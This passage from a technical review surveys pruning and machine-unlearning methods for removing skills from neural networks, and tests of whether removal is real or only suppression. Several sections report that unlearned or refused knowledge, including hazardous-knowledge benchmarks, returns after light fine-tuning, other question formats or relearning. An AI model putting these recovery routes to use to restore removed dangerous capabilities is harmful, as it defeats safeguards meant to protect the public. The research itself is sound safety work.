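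The recovery training may also have been long enough to rebuild much of what pruning destroyed. If it used the same batch size as the training from scratch, its 5,365 steps covered about 350 million tokens. The final loss would then be weak evidence of where the skill was before pruning. The early advantage of scored pruning shows that the choice of neurons made some difference. Llama's neurons therefore seem to differ in how much they matter for Python, but not nearly enough for the division into Python and everything else that clean removal would require.

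The paper connects this to a larger question about what general ability consists of. If a language model is a collection of separate circuits for separate tasks, it should be possible to move the circuits for one task into a small network. If its ability comes from a single algorithm that serves every task, a narrow network that matches the general one on its task might have to contain most of that algorithm. The strong results from random pruning are compatible with both views, since separate circuits could still be spread over the same neurons.

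### The missing tests outside Python

Michaud and colleagues state that they did not evaluate the MNIST and Llama models outside the skill they kept. The Llama results therefore show that pruning can produce a smaller Python model, but the loss on Python cannot show whether that model lost its French or its knowledge of Roman history. The model might keep a great deal of unrelated knowledge, because much of what it uses to predict Python may also help it predict ordinary text, and Python files contain comments in English.

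No replication of the narrowing experiments seems to have been published. Work by Dhoka and colleagues gives an idea of what wider testing of the Llama model would involve, although they removed layers instead of neurons and wanted to keep every ability. They removed two of the 16 layers from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B and measured six abilities before any recovery training. The last column below corrects for guessing, so 0 means chance level and 1 means the original level.

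| Ability | Original score | Share of score kept | Share kept, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Producing data in a set format | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Following instructions | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Refusing only unsafe requests | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Factual knowledge | 0.32 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

The raw scores in the last row are misleading. The pruned model kept 76% of the original model's score for factual knowledge, but the test offers four answers to each question, and the original model did only slightly better than guessing, while the pruned model did no better than guessing.

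A score near zero straight after pruning is poor evidence that an ability has gone for good. Only 6% of the pruned model's attempts to call a function were in a form that a program could read, so most failed before the test could check whether the model had picked the right function. Recovery training on 1 million tokens, with examples of all these kinds of task, then brought the six scores back to 83% of their original level on average. Dhoka and colleagues did not compare the pruned model with one that never had these abilities, so some of this recovery may be new learning.

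Sasaki and colleagues come closest to providing the missing evaluation. They also aim to keep one domain and forget the rest, but they use no group lasso and delete no neurons. Their method has the model generate varied text, then trains it to give every possible next token the same probability on that text, while also training it normally on the domain to keep. When they narrowed the 1-billion-parameter Llama model to medicine, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 13.1% to 0.5%. Its score on easy four-choice science questions fell only from 58.6% to 41.1%, well above chance. Many of the questions it still answered correctly were about biology or health, which are close to medicine.

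Sasaki and colleagues also trained a narrowed model further on 400 examples of ordinary instructions not specifically related to harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from almost zero to about 40%. They conclude that their method suppresses harmful abilities without fully erasing them from the weights. Nobody has yet reported the same test on a network narrowed with a group lasso.

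## Pruning skills out of ordinary networks

Training with a sparsity penalty is only worthwhile if ordinary training leaves skills too entangled to separate by pruning. The Llama experiments suggest that Python, at least, has no dedicated neurons. But Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron only on the skill they wanted to keep, while a method designed for removal can compare the neuron's role in that skill with its role in the one being removed.

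### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots make this comparison in a method they call selective pruning. They run the network on samples from the forget and retain sets and record each neuron's average absolute activation, which they use as its importance $I$. The score is

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The neurons with the highest scores go first. For example, a neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text has a score of about 3, while one that averages 1.5 on both has a score of about 1. The second is more active on code, but the method deletes the first, because losing the second would probably hurt both skills. The score ignores outgoing weights, so a neuron can rank high even if it barely affects the output.

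Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each step to allow for backup neurons. They tested three families of text-generating models (OPT, Galactica and Pythia) with up to 6.9 billion parameters, as well as RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and vision transformers. They tried to separate code from general text, Python from code in general, and birds from the other ImageNet classes.

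Pruning the largest OPT model had lowered its accuracy on code by about 35% by the time its accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Lowering code accuracy by 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. The neurons are therefore specialised, but removing most of the model's coding ability does a lot of damage to its other abilities. Birds were easy to separate from other images, while Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text.

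Removing a single image class was much cleaner. In a CIFAR-100 classifier, accuracy on rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. However, recognising rockets is a far narrower skill than coding.

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned attention neurons, which are the individual values a head computes before its output matrix is applied. The table shows the largest gap, at any stage of pruning, between the accuracy drops on code and on general text, in percentage points.

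| Model | Pruning MLP neurons | Pruning attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

MLP neurons were more specialised in every model except Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that dropout, which randomly silences activations during training, explains this difference. Pythia was the only one of the four models trained without it. But the models also differ in training data and design, so testing this explanation would require two models that differ only in dropout. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) only partly supports the advantage of MLP neurons. In unlearning methods based on fine-tuning, updating only the MLP parts worked better at sparsity levels up to 50%, but updating only attention heads worked better from 70% to 90%.

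### Important neurons can serve several skills

A skill can depend heavily on a few neurons that other skills also need. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) deleted the neurons most selective for the target task from task-specific language models. The models nearly failed when about 5% of neurons were deleted and collapsed near 10%. Deleting neurons associated with other tasks caused only a gradual decline, even at 35%. This is good evidence that some neurons matter much more than others for a task. But the collapsed models often produced incoherent text, so the deleted neurons were also needed to write coherently.

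Skills can interfere even when they share few important weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) selected a set of individual weights for each of several abilities and compared the sets by their Jaccard index, the number of shared weights divided by the number of distinct weights across both sets. Every pair scored below 0.033. For comparison, two sets of 1,000 weights that share 60 would score 0.031. Pruning one set could still damage other abilities, perhaps because a weight that ranks high for explaining things also contributes to refusing requests, but not enough to rank among the top weights for refusal. A small overlap between lists of top weights is therefore weak evidence that skills are separable.

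*SCALPEL* (2026) used low-rank edits, which change a weight matrix along only a few directions, to remove Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's ability to perform 24 language tasks. Most removals moderately reduced general language ability, and broad skills such as dialogue were harder to isolate than narrower ones.

### Pruning for one domain and testing the others

Some later work on pruning for a chosen domain also tests other skills, unlike the Llama narrowing experiments. *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a layer's output changes when one neuron is removed. A user can specify a language, a domain and a task, and the method deletes only neurons that matter little for each of them. It uses no recovery training.

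They pruned 25% of Llama3-8B and tested both the chosen skills and general ability, which they measured with English questions on science, mathematics and broad knowledge:

| Skill tested | Original score | Score after pruning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen domains | 59.8 | 53.2 | 89% |
| Chosen languages | 46.7 | 38.9 | 83% |
| Chosen tasks | 57.0 | 52.2 | 92% |
| General ability | 64.1 | 51.4 | 80% |

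General ability fell only slightly more than the chosen skills. Zhao and colleagues count this as a success because they wanted to preserve general ability, but it is discouraging as a test of whether skills can be separated. Most of the deleted neurons seem to have been ones that no skill needed much. A method that deletes a neuron only if it is unimportant by several criteria would tend to select such neurons.

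Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, found much more separation in DeepSeek-R1. Most layers of this mixture-of-experts model have 256 small MLP blocks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Dong and colleagues ranked the experts in each layer by how strongly the router favoured them in mathematics, science and coding. They then deleted the experts that were in the top 128 for one domain but not for the other two.

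| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Coding only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each deletion lowered the score in its own domain by 8 to 12 points and the scores in the other domains by at most about 2. The damage was selective, but the model kept 83% to 88% of its score in the domain whose experts it had lost. Most of each skill must depend on experts that the domains share, or on parts of the model outside the experts.

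Dong and colleagues found a stronger effect when they kept only the best half of the experts for one domain. When they chose the experts using 25 coding examples, the coding score fell only from 63.3 to 61.1, while the mathematics score fell from 77.1 to 38.0 and the score on a medical exam from 92.7 to 41.8. This narrowed the model's skills substantially without any training, though the other skills partly remained. The architecture helps because it divides the network into experts before training begins.

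Networks do not divide along every distinction between skills. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) found that pruning for different languages removed many of the same experts. A model pruned for four languages also stayed stable on Russian, Mandarin and Spanish, which were not used to choose the experts. Whole layers are too coarse to separate skills, at least in a small model. When Dhoka and colleagues removed four of the 16 layers from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, five of the six abilities they measured fell to chance.

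### Blocking a skill at inference time

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) conclude in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* that neurons are too polysemantic to delete safely. In Gemma-2b, for example, they found neurons that responded to both programming keywords and numbers. They therefore leave the weights unchanged and add a program that intervenes while the model runs.

Their first method, Neuron Adjust, records the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input to its nonlinear function on the forget set ($\mu_f, \sigma_f$) and on the retain set ($\mu_r, \sigma_r$). When a new value $v$ looks more typical of the forget set, the program usually replaces it with

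$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f}.$$

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 on the forget set, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on the retain set. A value of 5 is one standard deviation above the forget mean, so the program would replace it with −2, which is one standard deviation below the retain mean. The program makes this replacement with a probability equal to the forget set's share of the two likelihoods, which is about 97% here. In the mathematics and coding experiments, it adjusted at most 3% of neurons.

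The second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the neurons in a layer together. It defines a box that extends $\alpha$ standard deviations on either side of each neuron's mean activation on the forget set. If a query's activations all fall inside the box, the method stops the model and returns a message that the query is invalid. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, boxes across a range of sizes contained every mathematics query and no coding queries.

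Li and colleagues used Key Space Detection to block mathematics and Python together in Llama-3-70B. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 8.1% on school mathematics problems and from 61.1% to 0.5% on Python problems. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%. Neuron Adjust was less selective. For example, using it to block German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also considerably reduced performance in at least one other language. Setting up the methods for the 8-billion-parameter model took less than 15 minutes on one GPU.

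Neither method changes the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the extra program. Li and colleagues describe the skills as effectively erased, but the methods only suppress them. Key Space Detection only has to recognise the type of question, so its success shows that mathematics and coding questions produce different activations, but not that different neurons solve them.

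Li and colleagues also tried selective pruning. It removed mathematics while preserving coding, but when they tried to remove coding and preserve mathematics, the model produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of its neurons. They attribute this failure to neurons that both skills share. The retain set may also be responsible. Pochinkov and Schoots used general text, but Li and colleagues apparently used only mathematics problems, which would leave neurons needed for ordinary prose unprotected.

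### Making a network sparse before unlearning

Pruning can also prepare a network for a different unlearning method. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) set the smallest 95% of the weights in a ResNet-18 image classifier to zero, then made it forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They judged the result against a network retrained from scratch without that class.

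They tried four unlearning methods. Fine-tuning continues training on the other classes, and gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. Fisher forgetting adds noise to the weights, while influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forgotten examples. The table gives the error rate on the forgotten class and the average distance from the retrained network on four measures. The retrained network's error rate on the forgotten class is 100%.

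| Method | Error, dense | Error, sparse | Average gap, dense | Average gap, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.5% | 73.6% | 25.8 | 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1% | 98.1% | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Fisher forgetting | 79.9% | 94.8% | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8% | 99.5% | 5.4 | 1.1 |

Sparsity brought every method closer to retraining, but it also lowered the retrained network's test accuracy by three points. Gradient ascent damaged the remaining classes more in the sparse network, where accuracy on their training images was 87.7%, compared with 92.6% in the dense network.

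Jia and colleagues explain the benefit with a bound on the distance between the weights after gradient ascent and after retraining:

$$\text{error} = O\bigl(\eta^2\, t\,\lVert m \odot (\theta_t - \theta_0)\rVert\,\sigma(m)\bigr).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ the number of training steps, $\theta_t - \theta_0$ the change in the weights during training, and $\sigma(m)$ a measure of how sharply the loss curves. The mask $m$ is 0 for pruned weights and 1 for the rest, so pruning leaves fewer changes to count and the bound shrinks. However, it is only an upper limit, derived for forgetting a single example, and networks with similar weights can still behave differently.

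In the same paper, Jia and colleagues test a sparsity penalty directly by adding an L1 penalty to fine-tuning on the remaining data. They report that this improved forgetting by 77%. Elsewhere they write percentage-point differences as percentages, so the error on the forgotten class probably rose from 22.5% to nearly 100%. Unlike the group lasso experiments, this one includes a control without the penalty. But the penalty acts on individual weights, the experiment removes only one image class, and the penalty might only have cut the connections to that class's output.

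The penalty can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment on forgetting a random tenth of the training images, test accuracy was 87.3% with a constant penalty, compared with 94.4% for retraining. A penalty that started strong and declined gave 91.3%, slightly better than the 90.1% for fine-tuning without a penalty.

In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that this approach has two problems: the choice of pruned weights can depend on the deleted data, and ordinary unlearning leaves that choice in place. They retrained a ResNet-18 without 5% of its data, pruned 60% of its weights again, and found that only about 58% of the pruned positions matched the original ones. But if "match" means the share of one selection that is also in the other, two random selections of 60% of the weights would match in about 60% of their positions. Retraining on the same data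 with a new random seed would show how much the deleted data mattered.

They also object to the use of membership inference, an attack that guesses whether an example was in the training data. They found that small changes in the mix of data used for the attack could produce almost any score. Such a score is one of the four measures in Jia's average. Without it, the average gap still shrinks for three of the methods but grows slightly for gradient ascent, from 7.5 to 7.8. Sparsity therefore does seem to help, but the benefit depends on the unlearning method.

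### Neurons that multiply their inputs

Whether pruning can separate two skills may depend on the type of neuron. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (Nema, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies bilinear neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of their inputs, $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$, instead of passing one sum through a ReLU. A layer of them computes $x^\top Qx$, where the matrix $Q$ combines the weights of all the neurons.

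Suppose the correct matrix is a sum of components in perpendicular directions, with strengths $s_i$, and the network has learned the same components with strengths $c_i$. For squared error and infinitely small training steps, each strength changes according to

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = -(a_i^2 + b_i^2)(c_i - s_i),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on how strongly the current weights represent that component. No other component appears in the equation. To unlearn component $k$, one sets its target $s_k$ to zero. Its strength then decays, while any component already at its target stays there.

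This result assumes that training started from small weights and that $Q$ has lined up with the right directions. It also concerns components of $Q$, which may be spread over several neurons. Nema and colleagues therefore tested pruning separately, on inputs with three blocks of numbers and the target

$$y = x_1^\top A x_2 + x_2^\top B x_3.$$

The first term is the skill to forget and the second is the skill to keep, and both depend on $x_2$. In the bilinear network, each active neuron contributed to only one term, and many neurons were inactive. Deleting neurons removed nearly all of the first skill while keeping over 90% of the second. In a ReLU network, most neurons took input from all three blocks, and pruning damaged both skills about equally.

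Bilinear neurons allow the two skills to be separated but do not ensure it. For example, if each block is a single number and $A = B = 1$, the target is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 = x_2(x_1 + x_3)$. One bilinear neuron can compute this, and deleting it removes both skills. A ReLU network could separate the skills by using some neurons for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and others for $x_2$ and $x_3$, but ordinary training did not find that arrangement. Training with a sparsity penalty might find it, so this task would be a useful test of penalised training.

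Like bilinear neurons, Llama's gated neurons multiply two sums, but they first pass one of the sums through a nonlinear function. In a simpler experiment by Nema and colleagues, gated networks kept two unrelated tasks separate much as bilinear networks did. But Llama's Python skill is spread across its neurons, so multiplication alone does not seem to separate skills in language models. Nema and colleagues limit their claims to tasks with a clear algebraic structure.

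### Compared with penalised training

No published study seems to compare selective pruning with group lasso training on the same network and skills, with equal budgets and tests of both the kept and the removed skills, so existing results allow only a rough comparison.

Pruning needs much less data than penalising a network from the start of training, which requires the whole training set. Selective pruning uses samples of both the skill to keep and the skill to remove. Dong and colleagues used examples of only the skill to keep, and needed just 25. The group lasso method also needs examples of only the kept skill, but it used 20 million of them in the parity task.

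Pruning also takes less compute than penalised training, which took days even for the small Llama model. The same runs of the network produce activation scores for every neuron, without computing gradients, and Pochinkov and Schoots ran all their experiments on one consumer graphics card.

The damage to kept skills is harder to compare. In the parity task, the penalty removed one family of skills completely while the network kept the other, whereas removing most of OPT's coding ability reduced its accuracy on general text by a fifth. But the parity skills use separate inputs, while code and prose have much in common. Penalised training also includes many training steps on the kept skill, which selective pruning does not. A fair comparison would give the pruned network the same amount of recovery training.

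Pruning has the advantage of testing for entanglement in the network as it is. A skill that it removes cleanly was already separable, but if it fails, the skills may be entangled or the scores may have picked the wrong neurons. Penalised training changes the network before pruning, so its success cannot show that the skills were separate beforehand. It can show that the network is able to perform the kept skill without the parts that the other skills need, even if ordinary training had mixed the skills together.

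## Unlearning in ordinary networks and the tests for real removal

Most unlearning methods keep all the neurons and train a finished network a little further, with a loss that lowers its performance on the forget set and protects its performance on the retain set. A low score on the forget set afterwards could mean either removal or suppression.

### Removal compared with suppression

Comparing the edited network with one that never had the skill, as Lee and colleagues do, gives a definition of removal. Let $A_{\text{edited}}(m)$ be the edited network's score on the skill after further training on $m$ examples of it, and $A_{\text{never}}(m)$ the score of a network that gets the same further training but had never learned the skill. A method has removed the skill if

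$$A_{\text{edited}}(m) \approx A_{\text{never}}(m) \quad \text{for every } m.$$

Under suppression, the two scores may agree at $m = 0$ and then move apart.

A recovery test also needs a network that was never trained on the removed information, because the recovery procedure can itself supply that information. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) reset the vectors that represent certain names in a small language model, and its recall of facts about them fell to 0.06. Copying in adapted vectors from other models raised recall to between 0.77 and 0.82. But copied vectors also raised recall from 0.03 to 0.60 in a reference model whose training data had left those names out. Much of the apparent recovery could therefore have come from the copied vectors rather than from facts still held in the rest of the network.

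Slow relearning can also be a misleading sign of removal, because a badly damaged network may learn everything slowly. In one experiment, Proud and Fram checked for this by teaching edited models eight invented facts. The edited models learned five, and the original model learned six.

Training a second large network without the skill is expensive, and few studies do it. Proud and Fram instead set a limit on the skill that anyone can get back. If $\theta$ is the edited set of weights, they require

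$$\text{damage}(\theta) \le \epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{a,\,f}\; M_f\bigl(\text{cast}(a(\theta))\bigr) \le \tau,$$

where $a$ is a recovery attempt within a fixed budget, $f$ is a question format, "cast" means rounding the weights for release, and $M_f$ is the score on the skill. Because of the maximum, an edit fails if even one format or recovery attempt brings the skill back. In practice this gives five tests:

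| Test | What it measures | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Performance when a user asks in the normal way | The method has not even suppressed the skill |
| Other question formats | Whether the network recognises answers it no longer gives | The knowledge is still in the weights |
| Relearning | The score after training on a few examples | Much of what the skill needs may have survived |
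| Neighbouring skills | For example, Python after the removal of Perl | The edit is too broad, or the skills are entangled |
| Weights as stored for release | The same scores after rounding | Results from training do not describe the released model |

### Representation misdirection

Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced one of the standard methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), in 2024. It trains a layer to produce a useless residual-stream vector on forget-set text and its usual vector on other text. For a single layer, the version that Proud and Fram use has the loss

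$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{forget}}\Bigl(\frac{h}{s},\, c\,u\Bigr) + \frac{\alpha}{s^2}\Bigl(\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{near}}(h, h_0) + \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{general}}(h, h_0)\Bigr).$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two vectors, and its subscript shows whether the text is forget-set text, text from neighbouring skills or general text. The vector $h$ is the residual-stream vector after the edited layer, and $h_0$ is the corresponding vector in the original network. The unit vector $u$ has a fixed random direction, and $s$ is the average length of $h_0$ on forget-set text.

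The first term is zero when $h = c\,s\,u$. The layer would then output the same vector at every position in a Perl program, unrelated to the code. For Perl, $c = 5$, so this vector would be five times as long as usual. The other two terms penalise changes on text the network should still handle, with a weight $\alpha$ of 2,400 for Perl. When Proud and Fram edit several layers, they average this loss over the layers and train only those layers' MLP weights.

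The loss does not refer to the weights that store the skill, so a network could minimise it by adding a large vector in the direction $u$ whenever it detects Perl, while leaving those weights in place. Proud and Fram cite 2024 work by Łucki and colleagues that fits this explanation: training on unrelated data restored benchmark scores after RMU. Unrelated data cannot teach the missing knowledge, so such a recovery shows suppression even without a second network.

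### Facts that return under other question formats

Proud and Fram tested RMU and other methods on public language models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters. In place of dangerous knowledge, they used harmless stand-ins such as facts about geography and film directors, and the ability to program in Perl. They wanted a method that would work on a finished model, withstand recovery attempts and leave other skills intact. No method they tested met all three requirements.

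The researchers first trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse certain geography questions, and both refused all 159 test questions. A smaller model then proposed answers, and the researchers asked the trained models whether each one was correct. When the right answer was on the list, the trained models picked it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model, so they had kept most of their ability to recognise the facts.

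Over all 159 questions, the procedure gave the right answer 83.7% of the time, while the small model's most common proposal was right 85.2% of the time, so an attacker would have gained little from the procedure in this test. Refusal training is also not designed to erase knowledge, so the result for RMU is more informative.

Proud and Fram tried 24 RMU settings on geography facts in two Qwen models. The eight deepest edits, at layer 27, reduced accuracy to between 0.47 and 0.60 when the researchers ranked possible answers by the probability the model gave them as completions of a sentence. When they instead ranked the same kind of answers by the probability of "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the top-ranked answer was correct for every fact tested, so these edits had not removed the facts. All 24 settings also damaged other abilities more than the researchers' limits allowed.

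### A programming skill that returns after eight examples

Proud and Fram ran each generated Perl program against a set of tests, using 33 problems with four attempts each. They allowed success on Python and on Bash to fall by at most 10 percentage points, and the loss on general text to rise by at most 0.05.

When RMU edited all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, the model's Perl skill declined slowly and then collapsed. The share of working Perl programs started at 93.9%, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between training steps 367 and 373. Such a sudden drop makes it hard to stop training after removing the skill but before damaging other skills. The researchers tried to stop at the right moment in five later runs, but in three of them Bash crossed its damage limit before Perl reached its target. They then added Bash to the retain set and ran five more, and Bash crossed the limit first in all five.

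Editing only layer 6 caused less collateral damage than editing more layers. The target was modest, to cut the model's success on Perl by roughly half. All five single-layer runs reached it within the damage limits, although the researchers chose the stopping points afterwards from saved copies. In the settings that edited more layers, at most two of five runs did. The settings also differed in which layers were edited and how strongly, so the number of layers alone may not explain the difference.

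After training on eight examples, all five single-layer models regained at least half of the Perl performance they had lost. Eight examples cover very little of a programming language, so the models must have kept much of what they needed. Some of the recovery could still be new learning, since the models also knew Python and Bash, and some Perl. A comparison with a model that knew the other languages but had never seen Perl would settle how much, but Proud and Fram had no such model.

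Their results also show why a test of a skill should measure the skill itself. During training, they tracked the probability that the models assigned to correct Perl solutions. RepNoise, which pushes internal vectors towards random noise, had cut Perl performance by 76% to 93% by the time this measure crossed a set threshold. Negative preference optimisation, which lowers the probability of forget-set answers relative to the original model, had cut it by only 8% to 15% just past the same threshold.

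### How rounding changes the result

Training programs usually store weights with high precision, but developers often release them in a 16-bit format called bf16, which has only eight significant binary digits. Rounding to this format undoes a change to a weight $w$ if the change is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring values, which is

$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 \lvert w\rvert \rfloor - 8},$$

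or between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight. For a weight of about 0.0123, half the gap is 0.00003. A change of 0.00001 disappears, while a change of 0.0001 survives approximately.

Gentle unlearning makes many small changes to a network's weights, so rounding the weights can undo part of it. In early runs with two other methods, Proud and Fram found that the fall in the probability of correct Perl solutions was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the models during training. A developer who tested only the training version would overestimate the edit's effect on the saved copy.

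Rounding to 16 bits can also hide a recovered skill. In the gentlest relearning test, 82% of the regained Perl performance disappeared in the 16-bit version. After stronger relearning, nearly all of the gains survived rounding, so rounding does not protect against relearning.

The number of weights that rounding restores is also a poor guide to behaviour, so the only reliable check is to test the version that people will use. In another experiment, Proud and Fram trained eight models to refuse less often. Rounding erased 37% to 41% of the changes to their weights, but it changed the number of harmful requests each model complied with by at most eight out of 200.

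### When the right weights are known

If researchers knew which weights held a skill, they could edit those and leave the rest alone. Proud and Fram tried four ways of finding the parts to edit, and none clearly beat untargeted edits. One of these methods, PISCES, seemed to resist recovery better than RMU. But several edits to randomly chosen features also resisted recovery, so the choice of features may not explain PISCES's advantage.

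Localisation methods are also hard to check, because nobody knows where an ordinary network stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the location in advance. They created 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. They then continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Text about a group's people could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

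Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues gave every weight a score, such as the size of its change. Their localisation precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. For example, if two forget-group weights changed by 0.5 and 0.1, and two others by 0.3 and 0.05, the forget-group weight changed more in three of the four pairs, so the precision is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

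They tested three current methods. AlphaEdit changes selected MLP layers in a way meant to preserve other facts, MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts to edit, and SimNPO trains the whole network to give the forget-set answers a lower probability. A fourth method, OracleGrad, receives the list of forget-group weights and changes only those, raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set. The table gives the results for email addresses in the smaller model.

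| Method | Localisation precision | Forget-set answers, tokens still right | Retain-set answers, tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100% |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100% |

SimNPO unlearned fairly well even though its changes were spread almost evenly over the network. It can do this by disrupting how the network retrieves an email address instead of erasing the address. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it also lowered the MMLU knowledge test score by 28.8 points, compared with 1.5 for OracleGrad.

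Boglioni and colleagues then trained the edited models on questions about other people and counted how many of 100 forgotten profiles leaked. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many email addresses, SimNPO fewer and OracleGrad the fewest. The models could not have learned these addresses from data about other people, so the leaks are direct evidence that the addresses had been suppressed rather than removed. But SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad at preventing leaks of phone numbers and driver's licences, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. A method therefore doesn't always need precise edits to prevent leaks in this test.

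The results support the idea that knowing where information is stored makes it easier to remove. But Boglioni and colleagues did not also run OracleGrad's simple method on all the weights, so some of OracleGrad's advantage over the other methods could come from its loss function.

The *LACUNA* results do not show that a sparsity penalty can identify which weights store particular information. In *LACUNA*, the researchers chose the weights and labelled the data, whereas a group lasso is given neither a list of weights nor labels for skills. It could leave a network with few neurons without indicating which ones store an email address. *LACUNA* also concerns facts about individuals, which may be easier to confine than a broad skill such as coding.

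Even in these models, the chosen weights are not a removable part. They were also trained on ordinary text, so they probably contribute to general language ability, and setting them all to zero could do much more damage than OracleGrad's selective changes. The main experiments also used scattered single weights, but in preliminary tests the models memorised about as much when the chosen weights formed whole neurons and attention heads. Whole groups can therefore at least store this kind of data.

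### A localisation method with better results

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, are more optimistic about finding a skill in an ordinary network. Their method, LOCUS, uses pairs of prompts on the same topic, one with a hazardous purpose and one with a harmless one. It swaps activations between the two prompts to find the parts of the network that most affect the model's preference for the right answer to the hazardous question. Within each part, it finds the main directions in which the activations differ between the prompts and takes out any overlap with directions that general tasks need. If the remaining directions form the columns of $Q$, it changes the weight matrix $W$ to

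$$W' = W(I - \kappa\,QQ^\top),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the edit. At $\kappa = 1$, the matrix no longer responds to those directions at all. Further training on the forget set then changes a small share of the weights, with an adjustment that limits harm to general tasks.

LOCUS lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 62.1% to 38.9% on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The model kept 95.8% of its general ability by the paper's combined measure. Its MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 64.9%, whereas gradient ascent on the whole network lowered it to 56.8%.

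The edits were also selective between neighbouring subjects:

| Subject removed from Qwen3-8B | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 61.7% | 59.9% |
| Biology | 37.8% | 61.2% | 59.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 64.1% | 39.9% | 59.1% |
| Chemistry | 64.3% | 61.0% | 38.9% |

For small edits, changing the parts that LOCUS selected generally lowered accuracy much more than changing the same number of random parts. This is good evidence that the location matters. Proud and Fram could not show this with the methods they tried, which did not include LOCUS.

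The evidence for removal is weaker. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, and the edited model kept more than a third of its original margin over guessing. Das and Roy also measured forgetting in only one format, the probabilities of the answer options, and in Proud and Fram's tests RMU's apparent success depended on the format. The prompts in each pair differ in purpose, so the directions that LOCUS removes may partly represent a hazardous purpose instead of the knowledge itself.

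In relearning tests that started from similar accuracy, models edited with LOCUS generally recovered more slowly than those edited with other methods. The LOCUS models still recovered substantially, and Das and Roy describe recovery as delayed, not prevented. Das and Roy did not compare the speed of recovery with how quickly a model that had never learned the material would learn it.

### Why the original training matters

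The outcome of unlearning depends on the network as well as the method. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) applied the same unlearning methods to copies of networks saved before and after grokking, a sharp improvement on new examples that comes long after a network has fit its training examples.

In one experiment, a ResNet had to forget 15% of the training images in two CIFAR-10 classes. The table shows the effect of Fisher forgetting, which adds noise to the weights.

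| Network | Forgotten images | Retained images | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking, original | 86.3% | 79.3% | 73.7% |
| Before grokking, after unlearning | 83.6% | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| After grokking, original | 100% | 100% | 80.7% |
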